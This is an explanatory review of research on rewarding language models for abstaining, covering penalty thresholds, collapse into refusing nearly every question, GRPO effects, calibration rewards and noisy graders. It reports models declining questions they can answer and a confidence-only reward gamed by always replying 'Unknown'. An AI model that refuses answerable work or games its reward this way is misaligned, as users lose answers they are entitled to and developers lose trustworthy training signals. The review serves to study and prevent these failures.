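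The same experiment also tested adding caution at deployment, through a confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model on MATH with RLCR, a method that rewards accurate stated confidence, and let it answer only when that confidence reached λ/(1+λ). At a λ of 1, the two approaches performed nearly equally. At a λ of 10, the RLCR model got 42.7% of problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained with the penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Per hundred problems, the RLCR model gave about 20 fewer right answers and only 0.2 fewer wrong ones.

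This result is less decisive than it looks, because it may depend on the choice of cut-off. Raising the RLCR model's cut-off from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, but raising it to 91% cut its right answers from 80.9% to 42.7%. The model's stated confidence evidently clustered, with a large cluster just below 91%. A developer who chose the cut-off from test results, as Plaut and colleagues did, might have found a better one.

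### The same reward can produce very different models

The MATH model was right 88% of the time before any penalty, so it had few errors to avoid. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, where errors were much more common. It got only 50.1% of these questions right with no penalty.

| λ in training | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
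|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |

With λ at 10, the model declined 99.6% of the questions. Unlike on the logic puzzles, declining may have been the right thing to learn here, because the threshold is 91% and no version of this model reached that accuracy even on the few questions it chose to answer. A medical developer who sets a high penalty because errors are dangerous may find that the model is not good enough to use.

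The break-even penalties for the three steps are 0.65, 0.96 and 2.3. The first is about four times as high as on MATH, because this model is worse at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. The same models behaved differently on MedQA, another medical exam, whose questions describe patients at length. The model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 76% of those questions, compared with 54% on MedMCQA, though its selective accuracy was slightly lower.

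Jha and colleagues trained two models on MedMCQA, fixing the penalty at 1 and varying the reward for abstaining, and got an even wider spread.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
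| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

The top row matches the formula's prediction, since even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, which meets the threshold. The third row uses the ordinary three-way reward with λ at 1, under which one model declined 78% of questions and the other 16%. Changing the reward by a quarter of a point moved Granite from rarely abstaining to rarely answering.

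These figures come from only about 100 test questions, so a result near 50% could be off by ten points in either direction. That is too imprecise to rank neighbouring settings, but a gap between 16% and 78% is too large to be due to sampling error.

How often a model abstains before this training also affects the result. On maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and it never did after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues first trained another copy on examples to say "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong. After training with the same reward, this copy declined 81% of the problems and got 8.6% right, while the copy trained without those examples got 66% right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces, so it can't teach a model to abstain if the model never does, and a model that abstains too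 often may not recover.

### Penalising needless abstention

If a model has become too cautious, a developer can penalise abstention directly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this for a 3B model in *Abstain-R1*, using a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. A typical unanswerable question asks for the value of x² + y without giving y.

One reward almost reverses the usual scheme. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. On an unanswerable question, any answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. The developers must therefore know in advance which training questions are answerable.

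Suppose a model is unsure whether a question is answerable. It would have a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and could explain the problem if it is not. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable. Answering earns an average reward of 0.5(1 − u). With no penalty for needless abstention, abstaining earns u on average, so it is better when u is above 1/3. With a penalty of 1, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average, so it is better only when u is above 3/5. The penalty therefore means the model needs much stronger evidence that a question is unanswerable before it abstains.

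Liang and colleagues trained versions with three penalties and tested them on about 2,900 questions.

| Penalty for needless abstention | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The penalty worked as intended. At a penalty of 1, the model declined 20.4% of answerable questions instead of 36.2%, and answered 11.1 more per hundred correctly. Most of the effect came from raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5, and the small differences between the last two rows of the table may be due to chance.

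Penalising needless abstention recovered right answers but also increased errors. The share of answerable questions that the model got wrong rose from 17.7% to 22.4%, and it answered 14.3 more of every hundred unanswerable questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and how bad they consider an error. If 30% of questions are unanswerable, as in the training data, the version trained without this penalty gives 7.8 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 7.6 fewer wrong or unsupported ones. The two versions are then about equal for users who consider an error as bad as losing one right answer. Users who consider errors worse than that should prefer the version without the penalty, which declines more often. If only 10% of questions are unanswerable, the versions are equal when an error is as bad as losing about 1.8 right answers, so the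 penalty suits more users.

Liang and colleagues say their model keeps its performance on answerable questions, since it gets 57.2% of them right and the original 3B model got 48.8%. But when they left unanswerable questions out of the reinforcement learning, the model got 67.5% of answerable questions right and said "I don't know" to only 0.5% of them. Including unanswerable questions therefore lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about ten percentage points, even with a penalty on needless abstention, but it raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 4.4% to 68.1%.

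Even without an explicit penalty on abstention, a reward can also push a model to answer too often. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take text, images and sound. The model gets short profiles of four people, each with a photo and a voice clip. It must match a new photo, voice or description to one of them and answer a question about that person. In about half of the 750 test items, the right person is not among the four, so the model should decline to answer.

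The training rewarded models for judging whether two faces or voices match, picking the right profile, and answering the question. Only the question-answering task included cases where the model should abstain. All four models became more willing to answer after training. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed the most, declining 17.9% of the answerable items before training and 2.0% afterwards. Its correct answers to those items rose from 38.6% to 47.8%, but its correct abstentions on items with the person missing fell from 22.6% to 7.2%.

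Over the whole test, that comes to about 36 more right answers and 81 more wrong or unsupported ones. The training therefore helped only users with a λ below about 0.44. Oh and colleagues found that overall accuracy, which counts a correct abstention as a success, fell by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points in all four models.

### Small models and short answers

Nearly all these results come from open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which make many errors that a penalty can remove. The gain may be smaller for stronger models. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.3-70B with the three-way reward. Averaged over the four question sets, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, a much smaller improvement than the 8B model's, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

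In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5, without this training, got 65.1% of questions right and 28.3% wrong. The cautious 70B model gives 14.2 fewer right answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 and 7.3 fewer wrong ones, so the two score equally when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is about 1.9 times the reward for a right one. Users with a smaller λ would gain more from GPT-5.

The answers were also short. Each was a name, a number, a letter or a list of knights and knaves, so a program or another language model could mark it as right, wrong or an abstention, as the three-way reward requires. Even so, between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers that Mohamadi and colleagues counted as wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as a different way of typesetting the same fraction. A page of medical advice with nine sound statements and one false one does not fit any of the three categories.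 A developer who wanted to train on such answers would first have to decide how much the false statement should count against the rest of the page.

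## Why can a penalty teach a model to decline almost everything, and what prevents it?

Training with the three-way reward can leave a model that declines every question, even though it would score higher by answering the ones whose answers it knows. This happened to the puzzle model with a λ of 20. Che and colleagues explain how a model can stop answering questions whose answers it still knows, and why it is then so unlikely to start again.

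### How silence spreads

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fifth of its training questions and mostly guesses at the rest. With a large λ, answering everything loses points, so training makes the model less likely to answer. Most of this change comes from the questions it gets wrong, but the same parameters affect whether it answers any question, so it also becomes less likely to answer the ones it knows.

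A model earns points only for answers it gives. If it answers a question once in a thousand tries, training almost never includes an example in which answering earned a reward. The signal to answer more often therefore weakens as answers become rarer.

Developers usually guard against drastic changes with a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move further from those of the original model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of that difference.) If the original model answered nearly everything, the penalty pulls a model that declines almost everything back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens by the same factor as the reward signal, so both almost vanish.

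As the model declines more questions, it gives fewer wrong answers, so the average reward rises from well below zero to just below it. A developer who tracks only the reward will see steady progress while coverage falls towards zero.

The collapse requires three conditions. In the kind of model that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the answer threshold.
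- All questions share one mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and the internal signal that separates known questions from unknown ones has a limited range. A model that could adjust its decision separately for each question would end up close to the correct threshold.
- Abstaining is an action that the model itself takes during training. A model that always answers, and leaves the decision to withhold to ordinary code, cannot fall silent in this way.

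The condition about average losses is easy to meet when questions are hard. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with λ = 1. At its launch in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, even though all were free to abstain.

### The argument in symbols

The model answers a question with probability *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* is an internal score, so it nearly always answers when *v* is high. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, it scores *m* = (1 + λ)*p* − λ on average, and the question adds *a* × *m* to the average reward.

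Training moves *v* in the direction that raises the reward minus the KL penalty. The push on *v* is

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original model's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull back to the original model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries.

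If every question had its own *v*, the small factor would only slow training down. A question with a positive m would still push its *v* upward, and *v* would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is far on the correct side of the threshold when β is small. But if all questions share part of *v*, the push on that part is the sum of the pushes from every question. If the questions with a negative m outweigh the rest, the shared part falls for all of them. With β at 0.01, the KL pull balances the push only when the answer probability is around 10⁻¹³.

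Under these conditions, the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The reward curve therefore rises steeply and then flattens just below zero, much like the curve of a successful run.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage total silence. For a model that originally answered 99% of the time, abstaining every time has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Developers typically multiply this by a β between 0.001 and 0.05. With a β of 0.01, the model loses 0.046 points per question for abstaining, compared with λ points for a wrong answer.

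Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula would make the KL penalty grow without limit as the model approached declining everything. The model would then keep answering some questions, but only at a rate roughly proportional to β, so it would still decline nearly all of them. An entropy bonus, which developers add to keep a model's outputs varied, does not help either, because its effect on training shrinks along with those of the other terms.

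### GRPO turns every penalty into 1 when answers are rare

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the penalty the developer chose. In a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, a λ of 9 gives a mean reward of −1.125 and a standard deviation of about 2.98, so the wrong answer has an advantage of (−9 + 1.125)/2.98, or about −2.65. A λ of 1 gives a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the advantage is again −2.65. If the single answer is right, its advantage is +2.65.

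Once hardly any group has more than one answer, a right answer counts as much as a wrong one. The model then trains as if λ were 1, so its threshold for answering moves to 50%.

Suppose the developer sets λ to 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%, and the model has a 70% chance of getting a question right. While the model answers often, the penalty keeps its full size and GRPO makes answering less likely. When answers become rare, GRPO makes them more likely again. The model settles where a typical group has around one answer, so the group size determines how often it answers such questions. If its chance of being right is below 50%, GRPO makes answering less likely whether answers are common or rare, and the model stops answering.

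The model eventually learns nothing from most groups. When it answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so all their advantages are zero. A method called DAPO discards such groups and draws new ones until it has enough with mixed rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this cannot prevent the collapse, because each update then uses proportionally more samples and the model learns no more per sample on average.

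The evidence that GRPO changes the penalty is narrower than the evidence for the collapse itself. It consists of exact calculations and experiments that trained only a four-number decision rule on top of a fixed language model. In those experiments, the push on rare answers was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. When Che and colleagues trained whole language models, they used RLOO, which compares each reward with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

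### Silence on questions that the model still knows

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on short factual questions with λ at 4.5. In the training set, 80% of the questions were hard, meaning the model got them right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were easy, meaning it got them right at least 90% of the time. The model had to start each reply with either an answer token or a refusal token, so the researchers could read its probability of answering directly.

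An answer that is 25% likely to be right loses 3.1 points on average under this penalty, while one that is 95% likely to be right earns 0.7. Each hard question therefore pushes the model towards declining about four times as strongly as each easy question pushes it towards answering, and there were four times as many hard questions.

The test used 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was no more than 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right, so it had kept the knowledge and was losing about 0.7 points on every question by declining.

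A control experiment shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. It used the same data and random numbers, but the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept the KL penalty on them. The median answer probability stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. At the end of training, the reward gradient (the size of the push from the reward) was 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed models, where the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

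A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as fast but later partly recovered. It was cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to abstain. By step 10 its median answer probability on the easy questions had collapsed, and it stayed near one in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65 because the model was still declining many questions it could answer.

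The theory allows such a recovery, because the model can slowly learn to separate questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, even while it answers very few. But this was a single run, and the recovery took at least 20 times as many steps as Mohamadi and colleagues used to train their logic-puzzle models.

Che and colleagues built their training sets so that answering everything would lose points. They tested only one family of models, and did not test refusals in the model's own words, without a special first token. Wei and colleagues' models did not learn to decline almost everything under a λ of 1, possibly because retrieved documents let them answer enough questions correctly to gain points on average.

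### Groups that contain no right answer

A λ of 1 can still produce a collapse. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this value with GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions (NQ), a set of questions that people typed into Google. Before training, the model got 38.7% of them right and 55.3% wrong, so answering lost points on average. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, its accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely.

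Gao and colleagues attribute this "abstention trap" to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which early in training made up most of the groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining. In such a group, an abstention always has a positive advantage. Reducing λ does not help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it here as well. For example, four wrong answers and four abstentions give advantages of −1 and +1 whether λ is 1 or 0.01. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learnt to find more right answers.

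Their remedy, KARL, uses each group of replies to judge whether the model can answer the question. If at least one reply is right, a right answer earns +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If no reply is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

The KARL reward would still teach the model to decline almost everything, so training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A group of only wrong answers and abstentions then has no effect, because every response in it scores 0. The other half use the KARL reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward.

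| Share of questions with the simple reward in stage one | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows the opposite failure. A first stage with only the simple reward eliminated abstention, so the second stage had none left to reinforce.

KARL's balance between right and wrong answers, which Gao and colleagues describe as superior, is better only for users who put a low enough weight, λ, on wrong answers. On NQ, Llama got 34.9% of questions right and 11.5% wrong with the three-way reward, compared with 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong with KARL. KARL therefore gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so it scores higher only if λ is below 1.5. At a λ of 1, KARL scores 26.0 and the three-way model 23.4; at a λ of 3, they score −7.4 and 0.4.

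| Model and test set | Three-way reward: right / wrong | KARL: right / wrong | KARL scores better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.4% / 6.3% | 67.9% / 8.6% | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ (biomedical) | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 11.9% / 5.1% | 26.3% / 24.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.2% / 8.6% | 51.7% / 17.4% | 1.4 |
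| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 25.2% / 7.0% | 43.0% / 21.8% | 1.2 |

The clearest case of over-caution is Qwen on NQ, which declined 83% of the questions after training with the three-way reward. With KARL it answered more of them, but the extra answers were wrong more often than right, so a user with a λ of 1 would be better off with the three-way model.

The claim of superiority relies on a combined measure called Rely, which suits users who mind errors relatively little. For example, Qwen trained only on right answers got 37% of NQ questions right and 63% wrong, for a Rely score of 37.0, while the three-way model scored 26.0. If each wrong answer instead cancelled out a right one (λ = 1), the model trained only on right answers would lose 26 points per hundred questions and the three-way model would gain 6.8.

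KARL's extra errors arise because it counts a question as answerable if any attempt in a group is right. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each try has a 57% chance of giving at least one right answer in eight attempts. When it does, KARL penalises abstention as heavily as error, although a user with a λ of 1 would want the model to abstain.

### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

The three-way reward gives an abstention zero points whether the question was easy or hard. TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, varies the value of abstaining with difficulty. It estimates difficulty from p̂, the share of attempted answers in the group that were right, and values an abstention at 1 − 2p̂. This is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

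Using this value directly as the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with the three-way reward. GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group mean, so a higher reward for abstaining on a hard question raises the mean and reduces the advantage of the few correct answers. TIAR avoids this by computing advantages from the three-way reward and then adding 1 − 2p̂ only to those of the abstentions.

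In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, each abstention has an ordinary advantage of 0.38, which TIAR raises by 0.5 to 0.88. With three right answers, one wrong one and the same four abstentions, TIAR lowers the advantage from −0.38 to −0.88. TIAR leaves the threshold at 50%, but encourages abstention more strongly below it and discourages it more strongly above it.

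That should reduce needless abstention on questions the model knows, but it does not prevent a collapse into declining almost everything. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, p̂ is zero and TIAR adds a full point to every abstention, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

The measured benefit is also small. Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on the 31 test sets in AbstentionBench, using a score that rewards justified abstentions and penalises missed and needless ones. TIAR beat the three-way reward on 17 of the 31, close to what chance would produce. When they scaled the adjustment by 0.3, both accuracy and the abstention score collapsed, although scaling it by 0, 0.5 or 1 worked. They ran each setting only once, so they could not tell whether 0.3 is a bad choice or that run was unlucky.

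In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which are models that look up documents in several steps before they answer. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and an abstention earned a reward set by the developer. When that reward was fixed at 0.05, an agent trained from scratch abstained 99.9% of the time. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, and the same model got 49.3% right when abstaining earned nothing. But early in training, declining is easier than completing a search. Godin and colleagues' graph-walking program probably had the same problem.

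Zhang and colleagues prevented this by first training the agent on 5,000 example searches from a stronger model. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it still got 48.8% of the questions right.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. It measures s, how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right, and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − s^γ, where the "courage" factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering earns more on average than abstaining if s is above 50%. At γ = 0.2, the setting with the best results on their combined measure, the threshold falls to about 25%, which is equivalent to a λ of 1/3.

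AWA-RL then adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. It works out how often the model should abstain in each batch of questions and compares this with how often it does. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the basic reward for an abstention is 0.2. If the model abstains 60% of the time, the reward drops to −0.4, and if it abstains every time, the reward drops to −1. Abstaining then scores less than a wrong answer, so any attempts the model still makes have a positive advantage. If the model abstains too rarely, the reward for abstaining rises.

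| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no reward for abstaining | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| After example searches, no reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| After example searches, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| After example searches, AWA-RL | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

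When training starts from scratch, AWA-RL loses 3.4 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 19.5 wrong ones, so it breaks even at a penalty of 0.17 per wrong answer. When the agent can search, AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward is smaller but still useful. It gives 4.1 more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2 and only 0.6 more wrong ones, so it scores better if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below about 7. AWA-RL requires an additional model, which must attempt every training question before the main training begins.

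### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes abstention from the model's actions. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. At deployment, ordinary code withholds the answer if c is below λ/(1+λ). Because every training sample includes an answer, the model always gets feedback on whether it was right and can't get stuck declining every question during training.

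The reward gives 2 points for a right answer. Every answer also earns 1 − (Y − c)² for honest confidence, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. The term (Y − c)² is the *Brier score*, for which lower is better. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 2.96 in total. A wrong answer earns 0.36 at 80% confidence and 0.96 at 20%.

With the same training questions that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.05. In a simulation where the ideal policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, a model given the repaired training answered 44.2%, and a model that could abstain during training answered none.

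RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues at MIT developed earlier, works in nearly the same way. It adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer, and the model writes out its confidence along with its answer. According to *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, the method cut calibration error by up to 90% in a 7B model without reducing accuracy. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made the model's calibration worse than before.

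Training must reward correct answers as well as honest confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model rewarded only for honest confidence can earn the maximum by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its average Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong.

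| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | RLCR: 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty | The same with the Brier penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under RLCR, a model with probability p of answering correctly scores p² on average, so it always gains by becoming more accurate. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the model scores more by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

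Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen3-4B, using maths problems and questions about supplied texts, and they removed some of the texts. Two other language models judged whether each reply was an abstention. When trained on the Brier penalty alone, the model abstained on 94–97% of the text questions and got 1% right. When trained on log loss, another standard measure of honest confidence, it abstained on 95–98% of them. With either reward, it abstained on about 98% or more of the maths problems. With RLCR's reward, it abstained on 13–14% of the text questions, about as often as before training, and on 1% of the maths problems. It got 41.7% of the text questions right, compared with 43.7% for a model trained only to be right.

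The doubled Brier penalty had less predictable effects. In a 3B model, it did no harm on one set of maths problems but cut accuracy on a harder set from 41% to almost zero. The same model's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy text questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. The relative loss was larger where the model was less likely to be right, as the formula predicts.

Che and colleagues recommend that the reward for being right strictly outweigh the Brier penalty, so they use 2 points instead of RLCR's 1. At equal weights, the average score is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little reward by improving. They also warn against ignoring differences in confidence below the deployment threshold, even though all those answers would be withheld. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.75, ignoring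 them created a region with no training signal, and the model's confidence got stuck at 0.7499.

The weak point of their repair is the confidence estimate. In their experiments, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, and at first it gave low estimates for many questions that the model could answer. They did not test having the model state its confidence in words, as it does in RLCR.

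## What happens when the grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones?

A grader must judge whether an answer is right before the reward function can give it +1 or −λ. The grader may be a rule that compares the answer with a reference, a program that runs tests on code, or another language model. All of them make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (October 2025), where a rule may reject 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. A language model may accept a wrong answer that is fluently written. Developers who penalise wrong answers must therefore also decide which grading mistakes to tolerate.

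### How grader errors move the answer threshold

Suppose the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the grader marks it right with probability

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Under the three-way reward, answering now earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average, with q in place of p. Graders rarely mistake "I don't know" for an answer, so abstaining still earns 0, and answering is better when q is above t, the usual threshold of λ/(1+λ). Solving for p gives the threshold that training really rewards:

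p > (t − a)/(1 − a − b)

The formula applies when a + b is below 1, which means that the grader is better than chance.

With λ at 3, the threshold t is 75%. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and makes no other errors lowers the threshold to 0.55/0.8, or 69%. A grader that only rejects 20% of right answers raises it to 0.75/0.8, or 94%, the same as setting λ to 15. The model then learns to withhold answers that are between 75% and 94% likely to be right, so users miss correct answers that the model would have given if trained with an accurate grader.

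At equal rates, false rejections move the threshold λ times as far as false acceptances do, here 18.75 points compared with 6.25. Three-quarters of the answers at a 75% threshold are right, so false rejections can affect three times as many answers as false acceptances can.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the grader rejects more than 1/(1+λ) of right answers, even an answer that is certain to be right loses points on average, and the model scores best by never answering. That limit is 25% when λ is 3 and 10% when λ is 9.

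Real graders come close to these limits. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grader errors and report the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The formula gives these thresholds:

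| λ | Perfect grader | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| 9 | 90% | Never answer | Never answer |

The language model is a lenient grader, but it makes the trained model less cautious only at the lowest penalty. At λ = 3, the grader's false rejections outweigh its false acceptances.

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can compensate for them. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers and users need a 75% threshold, the developer should train with a threshold of 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, which means a λ of 1.5 instead of 3. Models trained to report confidence need a similar correction, because they learn the chance that the grader will accept an answer. The cut-off for their stated confidence would also be 60%.

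### Right answers marked wrong

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked a widely used rule-based grader on a collection of more than 250,000 maths problems. A 7B model answered each problem four times, and the rule marked 226,000 of its properly formatted answers wrong. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of those answers, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The rule usually rejected right answers because of differences in wording, formatting or notation.

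This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The share of right answers that the rule rejected (b in the formula) is much lower, and would be roughly 10% if the rule accepted nearly all the other responses.

False rejections also waste training data, because a group provides no training signal for GRPO when every answer in it gets the same mark. Early in training, the rule marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

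Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a 1.5B-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rule-based grader rejects. It adds about 6% to training time. TinyV raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to grade. Accuracy on that set rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while changes on the other three tests ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. The training questions were also ones where the rule was known to reject right answers, so the gain from training on an ordinary set would probably be smaller.

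These models trained on a right-or-wrong reward and had no option to abstain. False rejections could do more damage under the three-way reward. If the rule rejects the only right answer in a group, every response in that group is scored as an error or an abstention, and GRPO reinforces the abstentions.

Cai and colleagues correct the reward rather than the grader. One correction uses the false acceptance and false rejection rates to make the reward accurate on average. The other needs only the false rejection rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule-based grader's rejections. Both improved on uncorrected training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders, compared with about 11 points when the researchers added artificial errors that depended on an answer's format.

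### Which error does more harm in training?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a 3B model to write Python programs while flipping the grader's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems. Their theory predicts that training improves the model whenever the rate of accepting wrong programs and the rate of rejecting right ones add up to less than 1, and that within this range errors only slow the improvement.

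| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same rate, but only by 1.4 points. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found instead that false rejections reduced accuracy faster, in tests of two smaller models on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Sampling more answers per question did not close the gap.

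The difficulty of the questions may explain the disagreement. In Rad and colleagues' theory, learning speed is proportional to (1 − a − b) divided by the standard deviation of the marks, where a and b are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. For a model that is right 13% of the time, this makes learning about 2.3 times as fast with 70% false rejections as with 70% false acceptances. For a model that is right more than half the time, false acceptances slow learning less than false rejections do. School maths is easier for small models than Rad and colleagues' programming problems, so both results could be correct, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

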